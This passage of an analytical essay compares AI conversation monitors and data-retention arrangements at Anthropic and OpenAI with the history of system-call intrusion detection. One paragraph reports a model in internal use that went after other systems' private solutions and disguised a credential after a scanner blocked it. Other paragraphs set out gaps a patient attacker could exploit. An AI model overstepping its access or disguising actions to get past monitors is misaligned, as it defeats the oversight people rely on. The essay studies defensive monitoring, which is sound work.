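The supercomputing centre's records suggest how to measure what a monitor misses. Yang and colleagues started from attacks discovered by any means, then checked whether the monitor had raised an alarm. An AI company could do the same with crimes that victims, police or other companies discovered first, by looking for the offender's conversations and any flags on them. The numbers would be small and would leave out undiscovered crimes, but they would include crimes the monitor had failed to detect. This is possible only if the company still has the conversations.

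### What memory costs

When Anthropic released Fable, it introduced a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. Nothing changed for ordinary consumer accounts, because the company already kept their prompts and answers. The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep this data. It overrode existing agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

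Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company wanted records because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work, or may spread an espionage or extortion campaign over many ordinary-looking tasks. Anthropic also wanted the records to find and reduce false positives.

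By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The system deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. This limit protects privacy but also restricts the monitor to a 30-day window, which a patient attacker could outlast.

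The same problem arises when an AI model works alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns a model's own unwanted actions during internal use, not misuse by customers. In one incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been working on. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI noted that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

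OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning everything the model has done on the task so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low-severity.

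OpenAI gave no counts, and it acknowledged that a rerun does not always follow the original's course. It also said it had found no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a successful enough circumvention might have gone undetected. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and then tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions, as Anthropic had done with Fable.

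### Who keeps the records and who acts

Many of Anthropic's business customers accepted the case for keeping records but had difficulty with the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have strict rules about who can see certain documents, and their own staff already have the training and clearance to handle them. If another company holds their sensitive data, they may also have to notify every client and change contracts.

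OpenAI responded first. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's systems, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but do not see the conversation. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

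Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that the system protects data as well as zero retention does while letting Anthropic police malicious use. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated monitors analyse a rolling window of recent traffic. Alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers pay their cloud provider for storing the records and for every time a system reads them.

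| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic or the cloud platform that supplies the model | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | On the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | A few approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
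| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI only the type and severity |

Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases during the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in the meantime. If the company's argument for keeping records is right, its monitoring of those customers was weaker during this period. Anthropic presumably thought large, known businesses posed less risk than the general public.

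That may be true of the businesses themselves, but thieves sometimes steal their logins. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. The 1996 system-call detector was weak against stolen passwords, but it monitored programs. Here the monitor watches the account, and a thief's requests may look quite unlike those of the bank employee who owns the login, so anomaly detection suits this problem.

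Sending alerts to the customer has a clear advantage when the trigger is benign. A drug company's security team can find out in minutes that a suspicious series of questions about toxins came from its own toxicologists, whereas an outside reviewer might never be sure. Alerting the customer works less well if the person misusing the model is an executive, or if the whole company is a front. An attack that uses accounts at several companies could also be harder to detect if each company holds only its own part of the record.

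It is also less clear who must act. Anthropic's announcement says that customers control the review, but not what happens if they ignore an alert, as the team in Minneapolis did. OpenAI can still restrict an account, but its staff must decide from a category and a severity rating, without seeing the conversation that would show whether the alarm was a benign trigger. A customer who disagrees can appeal by sharing the conversation, which the arrangement was meant to avoid.

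Commercial security firms that monitor other companies' networks have long divided the work in a similar way, raising alarms and leaving the client to decide what to do. Analysts at such firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that they tended to send clients doubtful alarms as a precaution, partly because they feared looking incompetent if they stayed silent. An AI company that sends its alerts to customers has the same incentive to include doubtful ones, because the customer's staff will spend time on the false alarms instead of its own.

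## The record of practice: which design choices lasted

Developers of operating systems and security products kept only some of what researchers tried in three decades of work on system calls. Their choices are useful evidence because they and system administrators had to deal with each design's false alarms, delays and upkeep long after the experiments ended. Learned tables of call sequences like stide's are now rare outside research. The most widespread design is a fixed list of the calls a program may make, which works without recognising attacks.

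### More information about each call

An obvious improvement on the 1996 detector was to record each call's arguments, such as file names, as well as the call itself. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) proposed a detector that learns what normal arguments look like. *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006), by much the same team, described a fuller version that checks each call separately and ignores the order of the calls.

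One of its checks concerns length. If the file names that a program normally passes to a call have an average length *μ* and a variance *σ²*, a longer name of length *l* gets the score

`p = σ² / (l − μ)²`

By Chebyshev's inequality, this is an upper limit on the probability of a value lying at least that far from the average, whatever the distribution. Suppose the average is 20 characters and the variance is 25. A name of 30 characters scores 0.25 and one of 220 characters scores 0.0006, so the detector treats the longer name as much more suspicious. Malicious input often produces very long arguments, and padding makes them longer.

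Other checks cover the mix of characters, the structure of the name and, for arguments with few normal values, whether the value is among those recorded. A Bayesian network combines the scores, allowing for how reliable each check is. For example, it gives less weight to the mix of characters when a name is very short. The network raised half as many false alarms as simply adding up the scores did when both methods caught every attack.

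Mutz and colleagues compared their detector with four others on 25 attacks from the 1999 DARPA evaluation:

| What the detector used | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of calls | 3 | 208 |
| Sets of calls, ignoring order | 3 | 116 |
| Calls, compared with their nearest neighbours | 2 | 179 |
| Calls, grouped into clusters | 12 | 158 |
| Arguments of single calls | 0 | 39 |

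The data were audit logs from inside the attacked machines and may not have had the faults in the evaluation's network traffic. But all 25 attacks were buffer overflows against four programs, and the researchers had chosen their checks after studying known attacks. The result on their own mail server is more realistic. After two days of training, the detector averaged three false alarms a day over five days.

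The extra work did not noticeably slow a file-transfer server, even when its network connection was full. Other designs added more overhead. In their 2008 retrospective, Forrest and colleagues mention a rule-learning detector that ran four to ten times more slowly once it included system-call arguments.

R. Sekar and colleagues proposed a different addition in 2001, which was to record where in the program's code each call came from. A *read* from the part of a program that checks passwords then counts as a different event from a *read* elsewhere. According to Forrest and colleagues, this improved detection, reduced false alarms and let the record of normal behaviour settle about ten times faster than with sequences. Sekar's group estimated that the detector's own calculations slowed programs by about 3%. Intercepting the calls from outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, added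 another 100% to 250%.

A program's position doesn't show how it got there. The call stack, a list of the functions that a program has entered and not yet left, supplies some of that history. An attack can make a function return to the wrong place, for example to skip a permission check, while every call and position looks normal. Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues used the call stack to catch such attacks in *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* (2003).

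Feng and colleagues' detector caught two attacks that four other designs missed. On a file-transfer server, it raised false alarms about as often as their version of Sekar's detector, although its record of normal behaviour took up three times as much space. Feng and colleagues wrote the two attacks themselves, so the test shows that such attacks are possible but not that they are common. They also described a related attack that their detector would miss because the attack ran between two system calls.

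System-call arguments became a standard part of monitoring. Some endpoint products, which protect individual computers, also check the call stack behind suspicious events on Windows. Conversation monitors use arguments too when they read the contents of an agent's tool call as well as the tool's name, as Pramod and colleagues' monitors did. The nearest counterpart to position and call stack is Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which also uses internal state, in this case a model's activations. Researchers understand activations only in part, whereas a return address has an exact meaning.

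### Rules taken from the program's code

A learned record of normal behaviour is always incomplete. Wagner and Dean (2001) avoided this problem by analysing a program's code to find every path it could take and the system calls along each path. A call that fits no path raises an alarm. A legitimate run always follows one of these paths, so the method causes no false alarms if the analysis is correct. It also needs no training period, during which an attacker could slip an attack into the record.

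A detector with no false alarms avoids the base-rate problem, because every alarm is real however rare attacks are. Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008) built Korset, a Linux prototype that enforces such a model inside the kernel. They guarantee zero false alarms and say that Korset can stop previously unseen code-injection attacks.

The early versions were slow. Mutz and colleagues note that in Wagner and Dean's experiments, a single sendmail transaction took more than an hour to process. Giffin, Jha and Miller largely solved this problem in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* (2004) with a model that tracks function calls and returns. The model was about ten times as precise as a simpler one and took about as long to run.

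Code-derived models had another problem besides speed. They raise no false alarms because they treat every possible path through the program as normal, but a program's code often contains paths that its users never need and an attacker would like to use. Forrest and colleagues give the example of debugging access that an administrator forgot to switch off, which a code-derived model accepts. *Probabilistic Program Modeling for High-Precision* makes a related criticism, that such models cannot distinguish a path the program takes constantly from one it hardly ever takes.

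Complete models of a program's system calls never became common, but control-flow integrity, a narrower check from the same family, did. It stops a program from jumping to places that its code does not allow, and both Windows and Android use forms of it.

Conversation monitoring has no published counterpart. Nobody can read a list of possible answers out of a language model's weights. Such a list would be of little use anyway, because it would include the harmful answers the monitor is meant to stop.

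### Declaring what a program may do

Another approach is to specify what a program is supposed to do and have the operating system refuse everything else, which prevents attacks instead of reporting them. Sekar and Uppuluri (1999) argued for this in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications* because most earlier research had aimed to detect intrusions after they happened. The drawback was the work of writing a specification for every program.

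Systrace, a tool by Niels Provos, reduced that labour by helping the user build a policy interactively. Provos (2003) reports in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* that it blocks any operation the policy does not explicitly permit, without a significant loss of speed. The operating systems NetBSD and OpenBSD both included it by default, according to Tzanidakis in *Add an extra layer of security with systrace*.

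Even so, OpenBSD removed Systrace in 2016, and NetBSD had already done so. Slides from a 2015 talk by the OpenBSD project list "only one success story", a restricted environment for the part of the remote-login program OpenSSH that handles people who have not yet logged in. That use lasted ten years. Otherwise Systrace was "not easy to use intelligently", since a policy's author had to understand individual system calls. It also checked some arguments while they were still in the program's memory, where they could change before the kernel used them.

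Two simpler designs lasted. One is OpenBSD's pledge, which sorts system calls into a few named groups, such as reading files or using the network. According to the slides, the wish for such groups dates to 2003. A program's developer adds a line of code, usually run just after startup, that names the groups the program will still need. The program can give up more groups later but never regain one, and the kernel ends it if it makes a call outside the groups it has left.

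Linux's seccomp began in 2005 as a mode that allowed a program only four system calls. Since 2012, a program has been able to install its own filter, which decides what happens to each call. The filter can check simple values, such as numbers, but not text in the program's memory, so it cannot check file names. This limit makes seccomp less expressive than Systrace but also avoids the timing flaw.

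| | Systrace | seccomp filters | pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The user or administrator | The developer, or the software that starts the program | The developer |
| What they cover | Single calls and their arguments, including file names | Single calls and simple arguments | Groups of calls |
| Response to a forbidden call | Usually an error | Anything from a log entry to ending the program | Ending the program |
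| Use today | Gone from OpenBSD and NetBSD | Chrome, Android and Docker, among others | Most of OpenBSD's own programs |

Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel. Its default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, so an intruder cannot exploit flaws in the kernel code that handles those calls. An attack that uses only permitted calls gets past the filter without any need for mimicry.

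Declared limits cause a kind of false alarm, because lists go out of date. In 2021, a new version of the standard C library began using a newer system call to start threads. Programs in some containers then failed because Docker's filter did not yet list it. A learned profile would probably have flagged the new call too, but a developer who maintains a list can fix the mistake for everyone by adding one entry.

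Nobody can list a general assistant's permitted conversations the way pledge lists a program's permitted calls, but an agent's permitted tools can be listed. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code let users specify which commands the agent may run without asking, and in 2025 OpenAI's Codex used seccomp itself on Linux to confine the commands its agent ran. A list of permitted tools can reduce the damage that a monitor has to watch for, but it cannot replace the monitor, because permission to send email, for example, does not restrict what the email contains.

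### Slowing a program down

Most security mechanisms either allow an action or block it, which makes every false alarm expensive. The New Mexico group's Linux extension pH used delays instead. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, explain that pH counts how many of a program's last 128 calls were anomalous. If that number, *n*, is above zero, the delay before each call is

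`delay = 2^n × a constant`

With the constant at the 0.04 seconds they used in their tests, the delays grow as follows:

| Anomalous calls among the last 128 | Delay before each call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 10 | 41 seconds |
| 16 | 44 minutes |
| 20 | Nearly 12 hours |

Long delays can disconnect an intruder, because many network connections close after long enough without traffic. pH could also stop a suspicious program from starting another program, which is often how an intruder gets control of the machine.

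Somayaji and Forrest tried both responses on three attacks:

| Attack | Effect of delays | Effect of blocking new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Back door in the remote-login program SSH | The intruder got in but had a slow connection | Stopped the attack |
| Buffer overflow in SSH | The intruder got in, with at least 80 seconds of delays | Stopped the attack |
| Attack through sendmail on a flaw in the kernel | Delays of at least two hours | None |

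Delays alone failed to keep the intruder out in two attacks, because those attacks produced only four or five anomalies. Delays were effective against the noisy attack, in which a single process produced 47. A response that grows with the number of anomalies therefore depends on the attack lasting long enough for them to accumulate.

The monitoring itself was fast enough for daily use. Compiling the Linux kernel took about 4% longer, and the video game Quake 2 ran as fast as before. False alarms caused more trouble than this overhead when the researchers ran pH on their own computers. pH slowed down desktop clocks and battery monitors because their behaviour changed when someone moved a window. A delay to the program that controls the screen could freeze a user's whole session.

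Large programs such as the Netscape browser had the opposite problem. Their behaviour varied so much that pH never established a normal profile for them, so it never delayed them. A graduated response reduces the effect of false alarms, but it still depends on having a stable profile of normal behaviour.

Linux never adopted pH, but delays survive in narrower uses where the trigger is easy to define. Login programs wait longer after repeated wrong passwords, a practice older than pH. A network product from HP limited how fast a computer could open new connections, because a spreading virus opens many quickly. Conversation monitoring has coarser versions, such as Anthropic's switch to a weaker model and OpenAI's range of measures against accounts. No published monitor slows the model's answers further with each new sign of misuse.

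### Sana's two layers

Steven Hofmeyr, one of the original researchers, founded Sana Security and turned the method into Primary Response, a product for protecting servers. Forrest and colleagues, who include Hofmeyr, describe two layers in the product. One layer prevented attackers from running their own code inside a program, regardless of the program's system calls. This also removed most opportunities for mimicry, which usually depends on injected code.

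The other layer was the anomaly detector, which blocked only file-system calls. An intruder needs these calls to read or change data, and most programs handle a failed file operation better than other failed calls. This layer also learned the normal arguments of file operations, which further reduced false alarms. Sana confined anomaly detection to file operations, where a mistake would do little harm, and used a different method against the attacks most able to evade anomaly detection.

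The retrospective gives no detection or false-positive rates for the product, so its success is hard to judge. The antivirus company AVG bought Sana in 2009, and Primary Response disappeared as a separate product. The layered arrangement is now common. Operating systems have several built-in protections that make code injection harder, and endpoint products look for attacks that get past them. AI companies similarly place a cascade of classifiers behind a model's trained refusals.

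### The 2008 verdict

The New Mexico group took five design principles from the immune system, which protects a body without central control or advance knowledge of every disease. In 2008, Forrest and colleagues judged how the rest of computer security had received them. The last column adds the closest published counterpart in conversation monitoring.

| Principle | Meaning in the group's detectors | Verdict in 2008 | Counterpart in conversation monitoring |
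|---|---|---|---|
| Generic mechanism | One simple method for many programs and threats | Largely ignored | Guard models that accept any written policy |
| Adaptability | Profiles that keep learning as normal use changes | Disputed | A jailbreak detector that retrains on its own predictions |
| Autonomy | Detection and response without an administrator | Largely ignored | Classifiers that stop an answer immediately |
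| Graduated response | A delay that grows with suspicion | Disputed | A switch to a weaker model |
| Diversity | A different record of normal behaviour on each machine | Widely adopted | None |

These verdicts come from people judging how their own ideas were received, and they are supported by examples rather than a survey. The verdict on diversity also depends on what is varied. Operating systems adopted one form of diversity by randomising where programs keep code and data in memory, which makes an attack harder to reuse on another machine. This varies the program under attack, but detectors that differ from one machine to the next, as the tables of printing calls at MIT and New Mexico did, remained unusual.

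The dispute over adaptability was justified because a detector that keeps learning can learn to treat an attack as normal. pH threw away its recent training data when a program produced more than 12 anomalies in a short stretch. But once a program had accumulated enough scattered anomalies over a longer period, pH began to accept that behaviour as normal. This kept harmless changes from causing endless alarms, but Somayaji and Forrest acknowledged that pH could still accept intrusions in the same way.

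Autonomous response has become more common since 2008. Endpoint products now often stop a program or isolate a computer without waiting for a person, though many organisations still restrict this, as Target did. Conversation monitors routinely act without human approval because no reviewer could check each answer in the few seconds a user will wait. Blocking an answer by mistake is also usually less serious than stopping a server by mistake.

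Forrest and colleagues complained that researchers kept making the method more complicated and that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a simpler one. Seccomp and pledge, the designs that later spread, are simpler in that they don't check the order of a program's calls, which was the whole basis of the 1996 detector.

### Monitoring kernel events today

Monitoring continued after operating systems began to enforce limits. Falco, an open-source tool that Sysdig released in 2016, watches system calls on Linux, mainly in containers. It usually collects them with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe. eBPF makes continuous monitoring much more practical than it was with the slow interception that Sekar's group had to use.

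Falco compares each event with written rules, so it is mostly signature detection. A rule can refer to the system call's arguments, the program that made the call, the program that started that one, and the container. Falco therefore kept the richer view of each event but not the learned sequences. By itself, it raises alarms but doesn't block anything. One well-known rule raises an alarm when someone opens a command line inside a container, which rarely happens in normal operation. An administrator who does this to fix a fault triggers the same rule as an intruder, so the rule is a typical source of benign triggers.

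Endpoint products from companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft record a similar range of events on ordinary computers, including new programs, changes to files and network connections. They combine rules written by analysts with machine-learning models trained on malicious and harmless software. These products resemble today's conversation monitors more closely than stide did, because both start from some knowledge of what harm looks like. Most endpoint products send their records to the vendor for analysis, whereas AI companies have begun to let business customers keep the records themselves.

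Learning from normal behaviour is still used, but in a supporting role. Some container-security products watch a container for a while, record the programs, files and connections it uses, and then report anything new. Other tools record the system calls a container makes during a trial run and turn them into a seccomp filter. This is much like the training phase in the 1996 research, except that a person can read and correct the list before anyone relies on it. The method also suits containers because each one tends to do a single job.

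Conversation monitoring has only a partial counterpart to a list of system calls. Zhang and colleagues' score measures how far a message is from a collection of harmless ones, but nobody could check that collection entry by entry and declare it complete, as a developer can with the list.

### Why a design survives

A design can last for reasons unrelated to how many attacks it stops. Systrace and pledge both restrict system calls, but systrace disappeared while pledge became part of most OpenBSD programs. According to the OpenBSD slides, systrace failed because it was hard to use and had a security flaw. Judging the idea by its adoption in 2010 would have wrongly suggested that declaring limits on system calls had no future.

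Defaults also affect how widely a protection is used. Docker applies its seccomp filter to every new container automatically. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many computers, long left the filter off unless an administrator turned it on. The filter is equally effective in both systems, but far more containers run with it under Docker's default than would under the Kubernetes default.

Pledge and learned profiles also differ in who does the work. With pledge, the developer does it once, and users have no profile to train. With a learned profile, every site must train the detector, handle its false alarms and retrain it after an update. This upkeep may be why learned sequences were less widely adopted, even if they would have caught more attacks. Nobody has compared seccomp, Falco and a modern version of stide on the same attacks, so we can't tell from their popularity which works best.

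Companies also keep designs that suit their business. A security firm that sells regular updates to its rules has little reason to promote a detector that needs none. Reliability can matter just as much. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, partly because the product runs inside the kernel. Microsoft has since been working on ways for security products to run outside the kernel, for reasons that have little to do with where attacks are easier to observe.

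The adoption record for conversation monitors is much shorter and comes from a handful of companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed probes as a first check on traffic. Their shared choice is a good sign that probes need little enough compute to run on all traffic, but it is much weaker evidence of how much misuse they catch.
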